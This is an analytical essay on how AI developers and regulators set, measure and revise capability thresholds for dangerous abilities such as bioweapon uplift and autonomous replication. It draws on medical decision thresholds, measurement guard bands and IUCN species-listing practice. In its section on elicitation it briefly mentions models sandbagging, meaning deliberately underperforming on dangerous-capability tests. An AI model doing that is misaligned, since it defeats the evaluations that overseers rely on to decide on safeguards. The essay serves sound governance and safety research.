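# Setting capability thresholds for AI that are neither declared too early nor explained away later

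## What a capability threshold is, and the two ways it can fail

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer, or a regulator, calls for stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing the work of AI researchers. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies built around such thresholds in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

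The developer usually decides whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It writes the threshold, picks the tests, runs them and announces the result, and it also pays for the safeguards if they are needed. It is hard for anyone else to check the developer's conclusion, because arguments over whether a model "has crossed the line" tend to confuse four things: the danger people fear, the words that describe the threshold, the measurement that stands in for those words, and the decision someone makes on a particular date.

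### One danger, followed through to a decision

With biological weapons, the danger is that someone without specialist training uses an AI model to produce and release a known pathogen, and many people die. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both descriptions are of harm rather than of a model's capabilities, and two people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how likely such an attack is.

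The written threshold describes an ability that would contribute to the danger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" biological threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. This difference between what a person can do with the model and without it is usually called uplift.

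Whether a model crosses the threshold then depends on what "without" means. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world with no generative AI as its baseline and considers "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. So a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if nobody disputes its abilities. Some developers compare a model with what is already on the market, including other AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, warns that this kind of baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little to what the last one made possible and the total keeps growing, though no single model crosses the threshold.

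Developers can't measure "meaningful assistance" directly, so they need an operational test, meaning a measurement and a score on it that stand in for the phrase. OpenAI's domain experts have written evaluations that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. Before running its automated tests, the company sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the level described. It can add slower and more expensive evidence, such as studies in a real laboratory.

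Suppose fifty novices attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of the work with the tools of 2021, and fifty others attempt it with those tools and the model. Five succeed in the first group and fifteen in the second. The success rate is 10 per cent without the model and 30 per cent with it, an uplift of 20 percentage points, though with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 points to about 35. The threshold's wording doesn't define how much uplift is "meaningful", so somebody has to either choose a number before the trial or make a judgement after it, and in both cases the harmless task is only a proxy for the weapon.

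The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software, and still treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better techniques. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public log of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. A low score can therefore result from a weak model, inadequate testing, or the model holding back, which is known as sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate heading for "deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on weapons.

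The determination, which comes last, is a named body's formal decision that a model has or has not reached the threshold. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself determine the decision. The group then sends its recommendations on safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which may reject them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A determination can also be based on models that do not yet exist. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*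 (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expected from future models.

### What a crossing obliges a developer to do

Under its own rules, OpenAI cannot release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its Critical level covers dangers with no ready precedent and requires safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would suffice, it must halt further development. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before it releases a model that has reached one, an internal body must accept a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended that review to large internal deployments of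 models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic's obligations have changed the most. GovAI recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unless others do too. For the amateur with a pathogen, the company plans to keep or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, and security for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. The industry recommendation is more demanding and calls for a strong argument that individuals and small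 teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with other thresholds in the same policies. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of the safeguards around it. A risk threshold concerns how much danger is acceptable with safeguards in place. An outcome threshold concerns something that has already happened in the world, as with Google's level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Anthropic at one time used a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also credits better algorithms, as a signal to test again. These terms are not used uniformly, and the Frontier Model Forum treats "outcome-focused" and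 "residual risk" as two names for one kind of threshold. The distinction between capability and risk matters most in practice. Good safeguards lower the risk from a model but do not change whether it has crossed a capability threshold, so a developer that cites them to argue that it has not is arguing about risk rather than capability.

### Too early, or explained away

Premature declaration means declaring that a model has crossed a threshold before it has the capability the threshold describes. In the biological case, a developer might declare the threshold crossed because its model does very well on written questions about laboratory problems, even though novices who use the model still fail at the laboratory work itself.

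Declaring a threshold crossed too early wastes money and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute, and wrongly determining that a model has reached the Critical level could stop development altogether. Unneeded safeguards also affect users. Knowledge that helps with drug discovery overlaps with knowledge that helps with weapons, so a filter against weapons work will hinder some people doing drug discovery. If a developer announces a danger and the capability turns out to be missing, staff, competitors and regulators also have a reason to discount the next announcement, which may be correct.

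A developer can deliberately act early by setting an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level, so that safeguards can be ready before a model reaches that level. Google's "alert thresholds", for example, sit slightly below the critical level because a model might reach it before the next round of testing. This is different from declaring a dangerous capability too early, because a developer who reports that a model has crossed an early-warning threshold isn't claiming that the model has the dangerous capability.

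Retrospective reclassification is the opposite failure. A model reaches the threshold, and the developer then changes or reinterprets the threshold so that the model no longer meets it. The developer can change the wording, for example by adding that the assistance must be "reliable", or change the test by raising the passing score or swapping in harder questions. Or the wording and the test can stay the same while the deciding body concludes from the evidence as a whole that the model has not crossed the threshold. This last route is the hardest for outsiders to detect because no published text changes.

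The harm is that a model goes into use without safeguards that the developer thought necessary before it had a stake in the answer. With biological weapons, the damage may be irreversible. Nobody can call off an epidemic or take back leaked model weights. Wasted computing power is a smaller loss, which is an argument for erring towards early action, but how far depends on how many false alarms a developer would have to accept to avoid each miss.

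### Correction or excuse

Thresholds do need to change, because most were written before any model had the ability in question, and some of the guesses were bad. One Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company always had the right to revise its policy, although readers could easily come away thinking it was more binding. That is a fair point about the text, but it also means that outsiders can infer very little from a revision alone.

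Roughly, an honest correction to a threshold starts from a fault in the definition that a person could see without knowing how any model had scored, while explaining away starts from the score. Motives are hard to inspect, but some signs are public. The stated reason should concern the danger, not the inconvenience of the safeguards. The developer should be able to run a back-test, applying the new definition to past models and showing which of them would now fall on the other side of the threshold. A change deserves more suspicion if it cancels an obligation that has just fallen due.

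To its credit, Anthropic records the reasons for its changes in a changelog, but the entries show how hard it is to tell a correction from an excuse. In October 2024 the company demoted its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. Its reason was that the ability, at the level first chosen, did not require the stronger safeguards. That reason is about the danger, so the change has the form of a correction. However, the entry omits how close any model was to the original threshold at the time.

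The same revision relaxed two rules about testing. Anthropic dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer between the score that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous, saying that the science could not support so precise a figure. It also lengthened the interval between some assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. Both reasons are believable. But Anthropic's log of updates disclosed that it had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic loosened each rule soon after failing to keep it, so this record can't show whether the rules were bad or just inconvenient.

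### Why compare with medicine

Doctors have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Blood pressure and blood sugar vary continuously, with no natural gap between the sick and the well, but doctors still have to decide whom to treat. Medical committees therefore chose diagnostic cutoffs, the values at or beyond which a person is diagnosed with a condition. When they later moved some cutoffs, researchers counted how many people gained or lost a diagnosis. AI has hardly any such record. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field's numerical risk estimates, where they exist, often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data.

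Medicine can provide evidence about how people behave when they have to draw a line on a continuous scale and then abide by it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because patients do not write their own cutoffs, and because medicine has millions of patients while AI has a few dozen leading models.

That evidence bears on three views of how to define an AI threshold. The first is that developers should fix measurable tests in advance and be bound by the scores. The second is that they should describe the feared outcome and judge all the evidence against it, since any single test can mislead. The third is a rule-out standard, which shifts the burden of proof by having a developer act as though its model has crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise. OpenAI followed something like this third approach in 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August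 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. By 1 September, the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

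## How a cutoff trades false alarms against missed cases

Whichever of these views a developer adopts, it has to act on evidence that only partly separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Some harmless models will score high and some dangerous ones will score low, so any cutoff will produce both false alarms and missed cases. Most medical tests have the same problem, and medicine has a well-developed mathematics for it that grew out of work on detecting electronic signals.

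### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the trade-off with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will misdiagnose some healthy people and miss some patients. Lowering the cutoff to 20 catches more patients but also misdiagnoses more healthy people. Scurich (2022) describes the same overlap in algorithms that select air passengers for extra screening, and points out that the overlap remains however accurate the algorithm is.

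Two numbers describe how a test performs at a given cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The false-alarm rate is 100 per cent minus specificity, so a specificity of 80 per cent means that 20 per cent of healthy people get an alarm. When a test gives a continuous value, a doctor can adjust both numbers by choosing the cutoff, as McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained.

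Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer. If radiologists follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is at least 5 per cent, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they lower the cutoff to 2 per cent, they find 15 more of the cancers but alarm 30 more of the women without cancer, although the test itself is no better or worse.

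A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff, from one so strict that the test flags nobody to one so lenient that it flags everybody. The area under the curve measures accuracy as the chance that the test scores a person with the disease higher than a person without it. An area of 0.5 means the test does no better than a coin toss, and an area of 1 means it ranks every such pair correctly.

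Changing the cutoff moves the test along its curve, while improving the test lifts the whole curve. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read a set of mammograms unaided, and months later read them again with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Sensitivity rose from 67 to 80 per cent with false alarms held at 20 per cent. The radiologists could instead have kept the old sensitivity and cut false alarms from 20 per cent to 8.

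Nobody can yet draw such a curve for a test of biological weapons ability. Radiologists learn from surgery or years of follow-up which patients had cancer, but AI developers have no set of models known to be dangerous against which to check their tests. Any calculation of the tradeoff for AI therefore has to use assumed figures.

### The probability at which to act

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and B the net loss that safeguards avert when the model really is dangerous. A developer that acts loses C if the model is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. A developer that waits loses B if the model is dangerous, which has probability *p*. Acting is the better bet when

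*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to *p* > C / (C + B).

If C is 1 and B is 19, the action threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The developer should then impose safeguards even if it thinks the model is 94 per cent likely to be harmless.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this idea in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. Doctors often follow it without calculating anything. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy.

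*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) builds the rule from four losses: those from acting or waiting when the disease is present, and those from acting or waiting when it is absent. B is the loss from waiting minus the loss from acting when the disease is present, so it depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 38 and safeguards would avert half of it, after allowing for their own cost, so that B is 19. If they would avert only a quarter, B is 9.5 and the action threshold rises from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. Weak safeguards are therefore a reason to demand more evidence before using them, but also a reason to look for stronger ones.

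The probability and the loss must also refer to the same event. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors count an outcome twice if they define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, and then use that event again to measure the benefit. AI developers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and a 1 per cent chance that a model with the capability would lead to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,900, which safeguards would prevent. B is then 1 per cent of 1,900, or 19, so the action threshold is 5 per cent and the developer should act. But a developer might multiply 10 per cent by 1 per cent, compare the resulting 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe with the 5 per cent threshold, and decide to wait. This would count the 1 per cent twice, because B already includes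 it.

Sometimes the developer can run another test before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this case. Below the lower one a doctor should neither test nor treat, above the higher one the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the test result should decide. This is because a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold, as the National Academies put it. Suppose a developer puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent and has a further test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent. A clean result would lower the chance to about 10 per cent, which is still above the 5 per cent threshold, so the developer should impose safeguards now. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can respond to a worrying score by asking for deeper study. By this rule, it should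 ask for more study before acting only when the study could change its decision.

The best cutoff also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, the stricter of the two mammography settings flags 4 of the dangerous models and 19 of the harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. That is still well above 5 per cent, so acting on every alarm is right even though most are false.

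Swets and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether to loosen the cutoff further. If *q* is the share of models that are dangerous, loosening pays as long as the gain in sensitivity, divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate, is greater than

((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (C / B).

With 5 dangerous models in 100, the formula gives 19 × 1/19, or 1. Moving to the looser mammography setting adds 15 points of sensitivity and 30 points of false alarms, a ratio of 0.5. This is below 1, so the developer should stay with the stricter setting. With 20 dangerous models in 100, the formula gives about 0.2, and the looser setting is better. So as AI models become more capable, it should take less evidence to set off an alarm. A developer that raises its passing score because many models now reach it is moving it in the wrong direction, unless it has also found a fault in the test.

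### Measurement error near the line

Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 and experts place the dangerous level at 50. Repeated scores for the same model form a bell curve around its true level with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds fall within 5 points of that level. A model whose true level is 48 will score 50 or more about 34 per cent of the time, and a developer that acts on a single score will then declare it dangerous too early. A model whose true level is 50 will score below 50 half the time, and the developer will miss it. JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement bodies, warns that the chance of a wrong decision near a limit can be as high as 50 per cent.

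Lowering the trigger to 42 reduces the chance of missing a model whose true level is 50 to about 5 per cent, but it also flags many more models that are below the dangerous level.

| Model's true level | Chance of an alarm, trigger at 50 | Chance of an alarm, trigger at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 40 | 2% | 34% |
| 48 | 34% | 88% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 55 | 84% | over 99% |

Engineers call the gap between the limit and the trigger a guard band. An industrial standard that JCGM cites sets the band at two standard deviations, which limits the chance of accepting a faulty item to 2.3 per cent. On the scale above, that would put the trigger at 40.

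A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. JCGM gives the example of police using a radar gun with a standard error of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only when the gun reads about 107 km/h or more. This makes sense if fining an innocent driver is worse than letting a slightly fast one go. A developer that wants clear proof before it declares a threshold crossed follows the same rule, which suits cases where needless safeguards would be worse than a missed danger.

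Repeating the test reduces random error. The average of four independent runs has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, half that of a single run, so a trigger at 46 gives the same protection as a trigger at 42 did with one run. But repetition doesn't reduce an error that shifts every run in the same direction, such as the error from poor elicitation.

### How large a buffer has to be

Models also keep improving while a developer tests them and builds safeguards. If the safeguards have to be ready before a model reaches the dangerous level, the buffer has to cover the growth in the meantime:

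buffer = growth per month × (months to test + months to build safeguards) + allowance for weak elicitation.

Suppose a developer's models gain 1 point a month, up to three months can pass before it has a test result, and the safeguards take another four months to build. The models could gain 7 points in that time. If users may eventually get 3 points more out of a model than the testers did, the buffer is 10 points and the trigger belongs at 40. If the models gain 2 points a month, the buffer is 17 points and the trigger belongs at 33. Adding 8 points to protect against random error would lower the trigger to 32 in the slow case and 25 in the fast one.

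The time to test includes the wait for the next round of testing. Lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, as Anthropic did for some assessments, would add 3 points to the buffer in the slow case and 6 in the fast one. The growth rate is probably the weakest input because it has to be forecast, and the formula assumes steady progress although a new generation of models may bring a jump. It isn't surprising that Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer.

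A developer can shrink each part of the buffer. Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running its early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level, which shortens the wait for a result. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model reached the early-warning score before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Pausing development stops growth, and a more precise test needs a smaller margin for error. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards as standard before a model reaches a critical level, so the company has fewer left to build when a model reaches the early-warning score.

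The drawback of a large buffer is that the alarm can serve only as an early warning. With the trigger at 25 and growth of 2 points a month, a model that only just sets off the alarm is still about a year away from the dangerous level.

### Many tests and many readings

Developers rarely rely on one test. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and treats any alarm as a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. The chance that none of the tests raises an alarm is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 41 per cent.

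The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a worldwide register that grades species by their risk of extinction. A species counts as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria, such as rapid decline or a very small population. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) acknowledge that a species is more likely to meet at least one of several criteria than to meet one particular criterion. IUCN still prefers this rule to averaging across the criteria, and compares it to emergency doctors attending to a patient's worst symptom without letting the healthy signs cancel it out.

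Using many tests catches more real cases. If each of the five tests would detect a dangerous model 60 per cent of the time, at least one of them will do so 99 per cent of the time. A developer can keep most of that benefit by requiring at least two tests to raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate then falls from 41 per cent to 8 per cent, while the detection rate falls only from 99 per cent to 91 per cent. Both rates are better than any of the five tests achieves alone, but they depend heavily on the tests being independent.

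Vague wording leads to missed cases. If a threshold is defined as "meaningful" help to novices, people can disagree about who counts as a novice, which baseline applies, whether the test is a fair stand-in for a weapon, and how much uplift is enough. Suppose a model has reached the dangerous level, and each of four independent readings of the threshold has a 30 per cent chance of producing the answer "not crossed". The chance that all four produce "crossed" is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. A developer that would rather not act therefore has at least one excuse 76 per cent of the time.

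Correlation changes both figures. If the five tests always give false alarms on the same models, perhaps because they share questions, the combined false-alarm rate stays at 10 per cent. If either all four readings give an excuse or none does, the chance of an excuse stays at 30 per cent. Weaker positive correlation gives figures in between. Negative correlation could push them above 41 and 76 per cent, but that seems unlikely for tests of one ability or readings of one sentence. Correlation also weakens the case for acting on several alarms together. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its weight, and five alarms from overlapping tests may be little more evidence than one.

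Real tests and real readings probably overlap a lot, so 41 and 76 per cent are somewhat high. But the number of readings isn't fixed in advance, and someone who wants an excuse can keep looking. With eight independent readings, the chance of finding an excuse is 94 per cent. The two errors also don't cancel out, because false alarms burden harmless models while excuses let dangerous ones through.

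When the data on a species are uncertain, Red List assessors work out the range of categories the data would support, choose one based on their tolerance for risk, and report the whole range (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026, *Three decades of classifying threatened species*). IUCN has left its criteria unchanged since 2001 while updating the guidelines for interpreting them 16 times. The meaning of a fixed text can evidently change a good deal, but IUCN publishes its reinterpretations, so outsiders can check them.

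### A lower level for lifting safeguards

Developers test a model again when they update it or find better ways to elicit its abilities. If the trigger is 42 and the model's true level is also 42, each test is equally likely to land on either side of the trigger, so two successive tests will disagree half the time. A developer that imposed safeguards at 42 and lifted them below 42 would keep reversing itself with no real change in the model. It could also try to get out of the safeguards simply by running the test again.

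A thermostat avoids this by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at another. If the developer lifts safeguards only when a reading falls below 32, a model truly at 42 has about a 2 per cent chance of losing them at each test. But mistakes then last longer. A model truly at 38 has a 21 per cent chance of setting off the alarm on any one test, and after that its unneeded safeguards stay in place for about nine more tests on average.

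IUCN gets a similar effect with a waiting period. It moves a species to a higher-threat category without delay, but to a lower one only after the species has met none of the higher category's criteria for five years. The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, is an example of what can go wrong after a move to a lower category. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) reports that the species moved from endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996, that its numbers soon fell by 90 per cent, and that it was critically endangered by 2008. The study it covers takes this as a sign that conservation work ended too soon, though one species isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

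As an exception, IUCN lets assessors correct a wrong classification at once if they recheck the species against all the criteria. They must also record whether each change of category is genuine. Suppose a population estimate rises from 150 to 400, enough to move the species to a lower category. If the known population grew from 150 to 350 and surveyors found another 50 animals, the change is genuine, because the growth alone would have been enough. If the known population grew only to 200 and surveyors found another 200 animals, IUCN attributes the change to new information.

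This exception would be awkward to apply to AI. A species can recover, but a finished model doesn't normally become less capable, so a developer that wanted to lift a classification would nearly always present the change as correcting an error. The exception would then cover almost every case, and the requirement to test again against every criterion would largely have to replace the waiting period used for species.

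### What the arithmetic cannot supply

None of these formulas gives a value for B or C. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 4 times as bad as needless safeguards should act when the chance of danger reaches 20 per cent, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should act at 1 per cent. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, only the second person will act, even if they agree on every test result. Nixon and colleagues think few doctors use the Pauker and Kassirer rule mainly because it requires them to specify all the costs beforehand.

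They suggest working backwards from the probability. For a given probability *p*, acting is worthwhile only if a miss is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm. In their example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if failing to treat her were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, which they doubt. Applied to AI, the method makes the judgement behind a decision explicit, though it doesn't settle how bad a catastrophe would be. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent and still declines to act is treating a miss as less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and others can ask whether it believes that.

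The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the code choose the level of risk they find acceptable but must define their criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. Other people may still think the chosen level is too high.

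The dangerous level is uncertain too. IUCN concedes that its own category boundaries "have to be subjective", because they divide a continuous risk into blocks. Suppose the experts who put the danger at 50 on the 0 to 100 scale are uncertain about that figure, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even before allowing for growth or weak elicitation, the developer would have to lower the trigger from 42 to about 32 to keep the chance of missing a model to about 5 per cent when that model has just reached the true dangerous level. A test with no measurement error would raise the trigger only to about 34.

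## The case for fixing measurable tests in advance

Even if the dangerous level is partly a guess, a developer can write that guess down before it has a result to explain. Before training, nobody knows which side of the threshold a model will land on, so nobody has a reason to adjust the threshold until the score is in and a product is waiting. Supporters of fixed tests therefore want developers to publish the test and the passing score early, and to accept the result. In the earlier example, cutting the possible readings of a threshold from four to one would lower the chance of finding an excuse from 76 per cent to 30 per cent.

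A published number also gives outsiders something to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a UK government recommendation that thresholds rest on observations so specific that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. A threshold of "half the tasks on this list" meets that standard if everyone has the list, while "meaningful" help to novices is too vague.

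*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, mentions a tougher standard called the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that such dangers are real. A policy passes if it would still work with a sceptic in charge of carrying it out. A sceptic could sincerely conclude that a model's help to novices isn't "meaningful", but would find it much harder to deny that the model had passed six tasks out of ten.

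### Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic's September 2023 policy was the fullest attempt to fix measurable tests in advance. It called for stronger safeguards if a model made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic gave a number only for replication, and was still working out the misuse threats and tests with outside experts.

The replication test used tasks that were simpler precursors to a model surviving and spreading on its own. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. Testers could spend up to about $1,000 on computing for each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic accepted one success in ten because it expected someone could easily make such a model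 far more reliable.

This was a low bar, which a model that failed nine attempts out of ten would usually have cleared. The policy listed five tasks, so a model had to pass three. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing any given task and about a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three.

To create a buffer, Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that narrowly missed the trigger would reach only about two-thirds of the dangerous level before its next test. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

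If a model triggered the test before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the result. If the model was close to the dangerous level, the pause would last until the safeguards were in place. If it was not, and the test had proved "overly conservative", Anthropic could write new tests and resume training after its board approved the change and the company published it. This clause let Anthropic correct a flawed test, but it could also be used to explain away a valid warning.

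### What happened to the tests

In the October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog, prespecified tests might miss new risks or be more cautious than the danger warranted, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

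Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts, in which staff would estimate how much further training and better elicitation might raise a model's scores before the next round of testing. It also replaced the replication trigger with a "checkpoint" that still used tasks of two to eight hours, but now in software engineering. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat.

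Anthropic had already replaced the listed tasks in its latest round of testing before it revised the policy. It disclosed the change and conceded that the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. It believed the new tasks better measured the same two-to-eight-hour standard. That may be true, but a passing score of 50 per cent means little if the developer can change the tasks. Anthropic had fixed the score but not the five tasks, which the 2023 policy called placeholders and warned would almost certainly change.

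Critics saw the revision as a step backwards. SaferAI, which assesses how AI developers manage risk, had expected the policy to become more specific as the field matured. It objected that Anthropic had instead replaced precise definitions with qualitative ones and was in effect asking the public to trust it. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that the decision now rested with two executives, one of whom, the chief executive, had a strong incentive to release models. The commenter had never rated the 2023 version highly either, because its clause on conservative tests let Anthropic "retroactively declare red lines green".

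The critics were right about the direction of the change, but some overestimated how firm the old policy had been. One commenter withdrew two points after another participant replied that Anthropic had never fully specified any test, and that executives would only approve or reject a case staff had already made. The commenter still maintained that the old trigger had at least depended on a test result, while the new one depended on an opaque internal process.

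People also argued over the 50 per cent figure. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it described a 50 per cent success rate as a "yellow line", its term for a score beyond which it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. One participant in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought Anthropic had quietly weakened its policy, which had made 50 per cent the threshold itself. Another reread the policy and concluded that the threshold applied to a broad class of tasks, while the yellow line applied to a particular set of five. On that reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but it had either picked a poor warning test or decided, without saying so, that the tasks were too easy. The first participant apologised. If informed readers couldn't agree on what the best-known number in any of these policies referred to, the policy hadn't met the UK government's standard.

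It also matters how close Anthropic's models were to the old trigger. Anthropic announced that they were "sufficiently far from the thresholds". An Anthropic employee added on LessWrong that the models' capabilities had been significantly under-elicited, but that the distance was large enough that this didn't matter. If so, Anthropic was not dropping a threshold that a model had just reached. But outsiders have to take the company's word for this, which fixed tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

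Anthropic has since moved further from fixed tests, saying in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Supporters of fixed tests can reasonably say that nobody has fully tried their approach, but the developer that worked hardest to write the tests in advance did not finish them.

### Compute thresholds in law

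Lawmakers have based thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't require testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and also requires large developers to publish changes to their safety policies.

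These thresholds measure the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and neither poor elicitation nor sandbagging can change the result. Article 52 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, can therefore require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

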